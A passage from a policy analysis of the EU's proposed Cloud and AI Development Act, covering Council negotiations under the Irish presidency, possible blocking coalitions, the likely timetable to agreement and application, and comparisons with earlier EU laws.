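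It is too early to tell whether the other political groups will support this. Magenta quoted Zingaretti in July as calling the Act "a fundamental part" of building a European digital ecosystem, but that was months before the draft report came out. Parliament's January resolution was cautious even about public contracts, and the members who voted for it have not yet agreed to tell private companies which cloud providers they can use.

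## What is the Council negotiating under the Irish presidency?

By early December 2026, national governments were still negotiating the Act in the Council. The Irish presidency had written two sets of amendments, which the Council had not officially published. Layla Wade, who opposes Ireland's data-centre policy, says the Irish text would make it easier for American companies to qualify as sovereign. Telecoms ministers met on 1 December, but accounts of the meeting do not indicate that they agreed a position on the Act.

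### The officials' work so far

Officials from the 27 governments are handling the proposal in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The Commission was due to present the text and its impact assessment to them on 16 June, 13 days after publication, according to the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). The Council's notice for 7 July lists a presentation and an exchange of views on Articles 16 to 31 and the annexes that set out the assurance levels and the evidence for audits.

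The officials planned to start on the purchasing rules, article by article, on the morning of 8 September. The Council of the EU's notice for that meeting lists Articles 29, 30, 32, 33 and 37 to 40. It leaves out Article 31, on private operators in critical sectors, which Parliament's rapporteurs want to make much stricter. The officials may have left Article 31 for a later meeting because this one was about public procurement.

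### What ministers have discussed

In late 2025, the Council of the EU (2025) planned a progress report on the Act for the telecoms ministers' meeting of 9 June 2026. But the proposal was only six days old by then, so the Council had no progress to report.

Ministers instead discussed the technological sovereignty of public administrations. According to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026), they welcomed the Commission's tech sovereignty package, which includes CADA, and broadly agreed on reducing strategic dependencies while preserving openness and fair competition. They also wanted to be able to work with non-EU countries "under clear conditions".

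This is weak evidence of how they will vote. Article 18 already sets conditions for approving foreign countries at level 3, and a government that considers them far too strict could still say it wants clear conditions.

Ministers wanted public bodies to be able to understand and audit their digital systems and replace them when necessary. They saw public procurement as a key way to create demand for sovereign services. They also asked for open standards and portability, so that a public body could move its data and software to another provider. CADA does fairly little about portability because the Commission is relying on the Data Act for that, so governments may want to add provisions on it to the proposal.

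The ministers' views on revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act could also affect CADA. They broadly supported keeping cybersecurity certification voluntary, but under CADA a provider would need a certificate to reach level 2 or above. Certification would therefore be mandatory in practice for companies seeking contracts that require those levels.

Governments also wanted a role in identifying high-risk technology suppliers under the revised Cybersecurity Act. CADA would let the Commission overrule the assurance level a government chooses for its own public services, and some of the same governments will probably try to limit that power.

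At the Telecoms Council on 1 December, the Irish presidency intended to reach a general approach on mobile satellite services, not on the Cloud and AI Development Act, according to the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), in *Geannoteerde Agenda Formele Telecomraad 1 december 2026*. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the discussions were mainly about satellites and the security of advanced AI. Cyprus's representative spoke on those subjects and on digital networks, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο Συμβούλιο Τηλεπικοινωνιών ΕΕ η Κύπρος* (2026).

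Ministers very probably did not adopt a general approach on CADA, since that would have been one of the main results of the meeting. It is less clear whether the presidency gave them a progress report, which could have been a minor item and would not have committed any government to the Irish drafts.

### The two Irish drafts

The presidency's drafts are documents 14918/26 and 15830/26. Cattan describes them as "not-yet-public" amendments to various parts of the Act. Wade links to a copy of what she calls Ireland's "counter proposal", so at least one Irish text has circulated outside the Council.

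Wade says that this text "lowers the bar" for the big American companies to qualify as sovereign, as industry lobbyists had asked. The claim rests on her reading of the draft and is hard to tie to a particular clause, because the Commission's text has no single test of whether a service is sovereign. The consequences would be very different depending on whether level 1, 2 or 3 became easier to reach.

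The Commission's text already opens levels 1 and 2 to American companies. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen acknowledged these companies would find it very difficult to reach the highest levels while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

The table shows five places where changing the Commission's text could weaken its requirements. Ireland has not necessarily proposed any of these changes.

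| Commission's text | Possible change | Effect on American-owned providers |
|---|---|---|
| At level 1, the provider's home country must not require early reporting of software flaws | Remove or narrow the condition | They could compete for the least sensitive contracts without worrying about US rules on cyber incidents |
| At level 2, auditors should check that the provider is "unable to comply" with foreign demands for data | Accept reasonable safeguards instead | Encryption might be enough if only the customer had the keys |
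| The audit annex seems to require approval of the provider's home country even at level 2 | Limit this requirement to level 3 | They could be sure that level 2 was open to them |
| At level 3, a foreign country must meet six conditions for approval | Drop or soften the conditions on foreign access to data and on sanctions | The Commission might be able to approve the United States |
| At level 3, "control" includes influence through board seats, loans and long-term contracts | Count only majority ownership | They could have more influence over a joint venture that still counted as European |

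The third change would be easy to defend, since the audit annex is probably wrong on this point. The fourth would alter a central part of the Act, because it could let American companies compete for contracts that the Commission wanted to protect from American law. Wade's description could fit either of these changes. Even the first two would matter commercially, because the Commission expects about 90% of public contracts to fall under levels 1 and 2.

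On data-centre zones, Wade says Ireland's revisions would "push further in the same direction" as its own data-centre boom, which the United Nations regards as a cautionary tale. If so, the Council would be moving away from the position of Parliament's rapporteurs, who want residents to have a say before governments choose the zones.

Ireland's interests are mixed because Dublin's grid has almost no room for new data centres. Extending the proposed six-month deadline for designating a zone would suit the Irish government and leave more time for public consultation.

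The Council also has to decide whether public bodies must buy services at the level set in their risk assessment. Article 30 does not clearly require this. Under the current draft, an authority whose assessment called for level 3 could argue that it was allowed to buy a level 2 service from an American-owned company.

The wording of Article 30 could matter as much as the criteria for level 3. Governments that want to keep their American suppliers have a reason to leave it as it is, while France and others that want strict rules have a reason to change it.

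### What individual governments want

The working party meets in private, so governments' positions on particular articles are mostly hidden unless they publish them.

**The Netherlands.** The Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen, sent parliament the government's assessment of the proposal on 26 June (*Fiche*, 2026). The economics ministry wrote it in close cooperation with the interior ministry, according to *BNC Fiche Cloud and AI Development Act* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026).

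The Dutch government has made a clear European definition of a sovereign cloud one of its priorities for the Act. This is a change of emphasis for a country that led the opposition to sovereignty requirements in the EUCS, the EU's unfinished certification scheme for cloud services. But a clear definition need not be strict, and American companies would also benefit from clear rules if they could meet them.

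*Kabinet blijft vaag over uitbreiding datacenters in Nederland* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch government supports a large expansion of EU data centre capacity but has not explained how the Netherlands would contribute to tripling it. Waits for grid connections are long in established hubs such as the Netherlands, so the government could easily support the target in Brussels and hope that other countries did most of the building.

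The Dutch House of Representatives included the assessment in a round of written questions due on 29 September, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng schriftelijk overleg (informele) Telecomraad (12 en 13 oktober 2026)* (2026). The questions let members press their government before an informal meeting of telecoms ministers in October, but they were not a formal opinion on the Act.

At the June meeting, Luxembourg's minister, Elisabeth Margue, called for "a balanced and pragmatic approach" focused on critical dependencies, according to Chronicle.lu's *Minister Margue Emphasises Common European Approach to Protecting Minors Online* (2026). In December, Chronicle.lu reports, she asked for a level playing field between European satellite companies and "our trusted partners". She also wanted satellite licence holders to have real operational control and to keep essential responsibilities rather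 than pass them to subcontractors.

Satellites are a different market, and Luxembourg has its own satellite industry to protect. But if Margue took the same approach to the cloud, she would probably accept some foreign companies while insisting that a European provider actually run the service it sells. That could be a problem for joint ventures in which the European partner owns the company but the American partner does most of the technical work.

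In the EUCS dispute, France and Germany were on the strict side, and Denmark, Sweden and Estonia were on the other. Those positions are only a rough guide to these governments' interests. Denmark's move away from Microsoft and Germany's later arguments for an open market suggest that both could vote differently on CADA.

### Who could block the Act?

The Dutch government supports more data centres and Luxembourg has called for pragmatism, but neither position is a declared vote against the Act. The EUCS groups can still indicate which coalitions would be large enough to block it. Blocking the Act takes either 13 countries or at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population.

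| Possible group | Countries | Approximate share of EU population | Could it block? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, the signatories of the 2022 paper | 7 | 20% | No |
| The signatories and Italy | 8 | 33% | No |
| The signatories and Germany | 8 | 38% | Yes |
| The EU's Nordic and Baltic members | 6 | 6% | No |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 4 | 58% | Yes |
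| France, Italy, Spain and any other country | 4 | At least 39% | Yes |

With Germany's support, the seven signatories, which opposed strict rules, could block an Act that excluded too many American companies. Otherwise, they would need Italy and at least one other country, or a much larger group of smaller countries.

The governments that supported strict rules are in a stronger position because France, Italy and Spain could block a weak text without Germany if they found one more ally. To get a very weak text through the Council, the presidency therefore has to persuade some of the larger countries that supported strict rules, as well as satisfy those that opposed the EUCS clause.

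These groups are only a rough guide to how governments will vote. A government might dislike the sovereignty rules but accept them in return for easier data-centre permits, or vote for the Act because it expects Parliament to change it.

### Should Ireland be chairing the talks?

Wade reports that in July, as the Irish presidency began, over 70 academics signed an open letter asking Ireland to step aside from the talks on some digital laws because they doubted its impartiality. Wade attributes the wider criticism to Ireland's dependence on large American technology companies and to complaints from other EU countries that it has enforced digital rules too weakly.

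Ireland has continued to chair negotiations on digital laws, including CADA and the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU rules on data, privacy and cyber incident reporting. The Council agreed its position on the omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Campaigners said the changes would give technology companies more freedom to train AI on personal data, and some accused the presidency of siding with industry.

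Wade reports that 24 of the 27 governments supported the omnibus position, so it is hard to blame the result on Ireland alone, since the others could have refused. The presidency may still have been partial, because the country that writes the drafts decides which compromises the others consider first.

Wade also cites a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, on how Big Tech companies stepped up their lobbying before the Irish presidency. The companies clearly thought the presidency mattered, but their lobbying doesn't prove that they persuaded Ireland. She also quotes a warning from UN experts about undue influence on regulators, which is less relevant to CADA because the presidency is negotiating a law rather than enforcing one.

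The concern about CADA is more direct, because Ireland had already signed the 2022 paper against the EUCS sovereignty clause. Other presidencies have national interests too, and a French one would face the opposite suspicion. But the critics are right that the presidency has influence over technical annexes, which ministers are unlikely to study closely. Changing one test for auditors could decide whether an American company qualifies for level 2.

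Ireland also ran a national consultation on the proposal. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Public consultation on the European Commission proposal* opened on 14 August and closed on 11 September. People could comment on any part of the Act, and the department said it might publish the responses and speak directly to some interested parties.

Four weeks from mid-August is a short time to study 91 recitals, the articles and several annexes. A company with lawyers in Brussels could manage it more easily than a residents' group in Dublin. The working party was also due to start reviewing the purchasing rules on 8 September, three days before the deadline, so people who used the full four weeks would have been too late to influence that discussion.

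The department wanted evidence for Ireland's national response, while the presidency is supposed to find a text that the whole Council can support. The Irish government has both jobs, and outsiders can't easily tell which one a particular amendment serves. Publishing the two drafts with reasons for each change would help other governments and the public see whether Ireland was correcting the Commission's mistakes or making it easier for American companies to qualify.

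## When could the Act be agreed, and when would it apply?

Parliament, the Council and the Commission aim to agree on the Act in the last three months of 2027. If they do, public bodies would probably have to start choosing cloud services by assurance level between March and July 2029. Both dates could slip, because neither Parliament nor the Council has settled its position yet.

### The official target

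The three institutions signed a list of joint priorities on 24 April 2026 and promised to deliver them by the end of 2027, according to the European Commission's *One Europe, One Market roadmap*. The annex to the Council of the EU's *One Europe, One Market Roadmap* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the "target for agreement" on CADA. The target probably refers to the informal deal that ends the trilogues, with the formal votes to follow.

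The roadmap is a political commitment, so missing a date has no legal consequences. The institutions chose CADA's date almost six weeks before the Commission published the proposal. They still seem to have expected difficulties. The Commission planned to propose CADA, a Quantum Act and a second Chips Act in the same quarter, but the roadmap allows about 18 months for CADA, 15 for the quantum law and 12 for the chips law. CADA's date is the latest the roadmap permits, and eleven other proposals share it.

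The institutions review progress every quarter and can update the list. At the first review, in June 2026, they recommitted to delivering on time, according to CDE Almería's *A solid start* (2026), a notice from an EU information centre in Spain.

The Industrial Accelerator Act, which would speed up permits for factories, is an early test of that commitment. The roadmap's target is to agree it by the end of 2026, but industry ministers were still debating it on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The institutions will probably miss that target, which was tighter than CADA's because the Commission had planned to propose the law only in the first quarter of the same year.

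### Steps taken and steps to come

On 24 November, heise online's *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (2026) reported that Parliament's draft report had just come out, days later than expected. Euronews had covered the rapporteurs' plans on 11 November, so the rapporteurs may have presented their aims before the document was available.

Telecoms ministers in the Council agreed on the mobile satellite regulation on 1 December, according to *Europos ministrų ambicija*, a press release carried by the Lithuanian news agency ELTA. They apparently reached no such agreement on CADA.

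Neither institution appears to have announced dates for the next steps. The estimates in the table allow five to seven months between the draft report and the committee vote, because the rapporteurs alone have proposed more than 80 amendments and more than one committee has to vote. The estimates also assume that little happens in August.

| Date | Step | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2026 | The three institutions sign the roadmap | Official | European Commission |
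| 3 June 2026 | The Commission proposes the Act | Official | European Commission |
| By 24 November 2026 | The rapporteurs' draft report comes out | Reported | heise online |
| 1 December 2026 | Telecoms ministers meet, apparently without a general approach on CADA | Reported | Chronicle.lu, ELTA |
| January–February 2027 | Deadline for other members' amendments | Estimated | Usual gap after a draft report |
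| Late April–late June 2027 | Committee vote | Estimated | Five to seven months after the draft report |
| May–July 2027 | Plenary mandate | Estimated | Up to a month after the committee vote |
| June–September 2027 | General approach or other Council mandate | Estimated | Usual June meeting, or ambassadors later |
| July–October 2027 | First trilogue | Estimated | Once both mandates exist |
| October–December 2027 | Political agreement | Official target | Council of the EU |

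Telecoms ministers usually meet formally in June and December. If they cannot agree on CADA in June 2027, the governments' ambassadors could approve a negotiating mandate in the autumn without waiting for the December meeting.

### How long did similar laws take?

Three recent EU laws each resemble part of CADA. The 2023 Chips Act combined industrial support with faster permits for chip factories. The Net-Zero Industry Act did much the same for clean technology and added criteria for public purchasing. The Data Act sets rules for cloud providers, including rules on how customers switch between them.

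| Law | Proposed | Political agreement | Time taken | In force | Time from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Industry Act | 16 March 2023 | 6 February 2024 | 10 months 21 days | 29 June 2024 | 4 months 23 days |
| Chips Act | 8 February 2022 | 18 April 2023 | 14 months 10 days | 21 September 2023 | 5 months 3 days |
| Data Act | 23 February 2022 | 27 June 2023 | 16 months 4 days | 11 January 2024 | 6 months 15 days |

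If CADA moved from proposal to agreement at the same pace as the Net-Zero Industry Act, counting from 3 June 2026, it would be agreed on 24 April 2027. The date would be 13 August 2027 at the pace of the Chips Act and 7 October 2027 at the pace of the Data Act.

The second interval needs a small correction. Article 48 of the European Commission's text would bring CADA into force 20 days after publication, the same wait as for the Data Act, but the Chips Act entered into force three days after publication and the Net-Zero Industry Act after one. The next table therefore adds 20 days to the time each law took from agreement to publication (4 months 22 days for the Net-Zero Industry Act, 5 months for the Chips Act and 5 months 25 days for the Data Act). CADA would apply a year after entering into force.

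| Assumption | Agreement | In force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the Net-Zero Industry Act | April 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| Pace of the Chips Act | August 2027 | February 2028 | February 2029 |
| Pace of the Data Act | October 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 |
| Agreement on 31 December 2027, then the Data Act's pace | December 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

CADA can probably no longer match the fastest of these, the Net-Zero Industry Act. Parliament and the Council both had positions on that act within nine months of the proposal. For CADA, the same deadline would fall at the end of February 2027, around when MEPs may still be tabling amendments.

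The lack of a general approach in December 2026 is not in itself a bad sign. CADA was then only six months old. The Data Act was more than nine months old when telecoms ministers took stock of it in December 2022, and most governments then supported the Czech presidency's work, according to Agence Europe's *EU ministers take stock of ongoing work on cyber resilience*. Negotiators reached a deal less than seven months later.

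In all three cases, most of the time passed before the trilogues began. Once both institutions had a mandate, negotiators needed about two months to agree the Chips Act and the Net-Zero Industry Act, and about three for the Data Act. At that speed, Parliament and the Council could finish their mandates as late as the end of September 2027 and still meet the target. The estimates above leave little margin, so a deal in early 2028 seems about as likely as one in 2027.

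### Who chairs the Council in 2027?

Ireland's presidency programme promised only to make progress on CADA, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026), which also notes Ireland's support for the roadmap. Lithuania takes over the presidency on 1 January 2027 and Greece on 1 July. Neither government appears to have said publicly what it plans to do with CADA.

On this timetable, Lithuania would have to broker the Council's position and Greece would negotiate with Parliament. Greece, like Ireland, signed the 2022 paper against the sovereignty clause in the EU's cloud certification scheme. Lithuania did not, but Baltic governments tended to favour American products for security reasons. Governments fairly sceptical of sovereignty requirements could therefore continue to oversee the Council's drafts until the end of 2027, although these positions are several years old.

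Italy, which supported the sovereignty clause, would chair the talks if they ran into 2028. That prospect would give governments that want strict rules slightly less reason to hurry, and those that want looser rules slightly more.

### What could change the pace?

The main reason to expect delay is that governments have argued about foreign-owned cloud providers since 2020 without agreeing. The Net-Zero Industry Act contained nothing as divisive, and its negotiators had a deadline because Parliament was about to break up for the June 2024 elections. The next European elections are in 2029, too far away to force a deal on CADA. France, which has pushed hardest for strict rules, elects a new president in spring 2027, so its position could change while the Council is trying to agree on its own.

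The ministers and officials working on CADA must also find time for the Digital Networks Act, a large telecoms law with the same target of late 2027. That law had reached only a progress report by June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Networks Act* (2026). The satellite agreement should free some of the officials' time, but if both larger laws reach trilogue in autumn 2027, Greece would have to run both sets of talks at once.

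Another complication is the Public Procurement Act, which would revise the EU's general rules on public contracts. CADA's purchasing rules are meant to supplement those rules. The procurement proposal also has a target of late 2027, and industry ministers debated it on 3 December. The negotiators on each law will have to follow changes to the other, or public buyers could end up with two inconsistent laws.

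CADA could move quickly because national leaders and a large majority in Parliament have asked for it. A threat to cut off an important American service would make it more urgent. Parliament and the Council could also agree on the data-centre rules and the lower assurance levels, and leave the hardest questions to later Commission acts. That would get the law passed sooner, but public buyers might wait just as long to learn what they have to do.

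### Is the Act tied to Chips Act 2.0?

Parliament and the Council can adopt CADA without Chips Act 2.0, which the Commission proposed in the same package. Parliament's file summary describes them as two draft acts. Its statement that CADA "needs to be read in conjunction with" the chips proposal is advice on how to understand the policy and does not make one law conditional on the other.

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and Chips Act 2.0 are already moving separately. The roadmap schedules agreement on Chips Act 2.0 by the end of June 2027, up to six months before CADA. Industry ministers, not telecoms ministers, debated Chips Act 2.0 on 24 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026).

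The two acts are linked in practice because CADA would reward the use of European chips in strategic projects and public tenders, while Chips Act 2.0 is supposed to increase the supply of those chips and bring their makers closer to customers. If Chips Act 2.0 failed, CADA's incentives would still exist, but few companies could use them.

The revised Cybersecurity Act matters more to CADA's timetable, because it affects the certificates that providers need for levels 2 to 4. The Commission says work on the stalled cloud certification scheme will resume in the context of that revision, which is due to be agreed by the end of 2026 under the roadmap. A delay to the revision would not stop CADA, but providers that relied on national certificates in the meantime might have to repeat some of the work.

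### From a deal to a law

After a trilogue deal, the governments' ambassadors and Parliament's committees check that they can accept the text. The institutions' lawyers and translators then revise it so that it has the same legal meaning in all 24 official languages. The formal votes, signature and publication follow.

The Data Act took almost six months to get from a deal to publication. Negotiators reached the deal on 27 June 2023, and Parliament voted on 9 November, after the summer break and the revision of the text. The Council adopted it on 27 November, and it was published on 22 December.

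The lawyers can correct CADA's numbering and cross-references but cannot change what negotiators have agreed, so negotiators would have to close the gap in Article 30 before the deal.

### When would a public buyer have to apply an assurance level?

The Commission's text sets no date earlier than one year after entry into force, when the whole regulation would start to apply. Based on the comparison with earlier laws, that would be October 2028 at the earliest, and more realistically between February and July 2029. Governments would have to finish their first risk assessments by the same date, so a public body should know by then which level it needs.

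The table lists the dates, assuming that the Act moves at the Data Act's pace and so enters into force on 21 April 2028.

| After entry into force | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Governments designate their first data-centre acceleration zones | October 2028 |
| 12 months | The Act applies; governments finish risk assessments and national strategies | April 2029 |
| Up to 15 months | Governments send the Commission their assessments | July 2029 |
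| Up to about 24 months | Public bodies finish moving from services below the required level | April 2030 |
| 4 years | The Commission reviews the Act | April 2032 |

The first two rows conflict because the deadline for governments to designate zones would fall six months before the obligation to do so applied. Article 48 makes no exception for that obligation. A government that missed the deadline could argue that it had not yet broken any rule. Parliament and the Council could solve this by listing the articles that apply immediately.

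The same problem affects the assurance levels. Each member state would first have to name an authority to handle applications, as Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) explains. If the rules on recognition applied only from 21 April 2029, a provider that applied that day could wait up to 60 days for its national authority and up to another 60 for the other countries, so its service might not reach the register until 19 August. The audit required above level 1 would add to the wait.

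For the first four months, public buyers might have to choose from a nearly empty register. Small companies could offer level 1 services from the start based on their own statements, but most other contracts would need one of the exceptions in Article 30. Opening recognition at least six months before the purchasing rules apply would avoid this.

**The Commission's later acts.** Governments would have one year from entry into force to finish the risk assessments, whether or not the Commission has published the method they need to do them properly. The annexes already set the criteria for the four levels, so audits could begin without a further act. But the Commission may also want to set detailed audit rules, and Parliament and the Council would have up to five months to object to them. To be sure the rules are in place by 21 April 2029, the Commission would have to adopt them by 21 November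 2028, seven months after the Act entered into force.

In its financial statement, the Commission plans for only 25 full-time staff to do this work from 2028, ten of them additional. They would write guidance and later acts, help governments set up zones, and oversee joint purchasing and the register, which an outside contractor would build. The Commission puts the cost to the EU budget at €34.6 million over 2028–2034, plus €54.3 million covered by fees from public bodies. These amounts are small, but they depend on the negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget.

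Parliament and the Council could also make CADA apply later than the Commission proposed. The Commission proposed that the Data Act apply a year after entry into force, and Parliament and the Council extended this to 20 months. The same change to CADA would move its start from April to December 2029. Public buyers and American providers would have reason to ask for this delay.

A late application date would make it harder to triple data-centre capacity by 2030, a goal that is already tight. The Commission also wants developers to be able to get all their permits in under 18 months by 2030. If the Act applied from April 2029, a developer that applied for permits immediately and waited the full 12 months would start building in April 2030. Almost all the capacity running by the end of 2030 would therefore have to come from projects that began under the existing rules.

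The purchasing rules could affect contracts signed before they apply. Suppose a tax authority signs a five-year cloud contract in early 2029 with a provider at level 1, and the government's assessment then puts the authority's records at level 3. The authority would have at most a year to move them, perhaps while still paying for the old service. A careful buyer would therefore ask for an early termination right in any long contract it signs from 2028 on.
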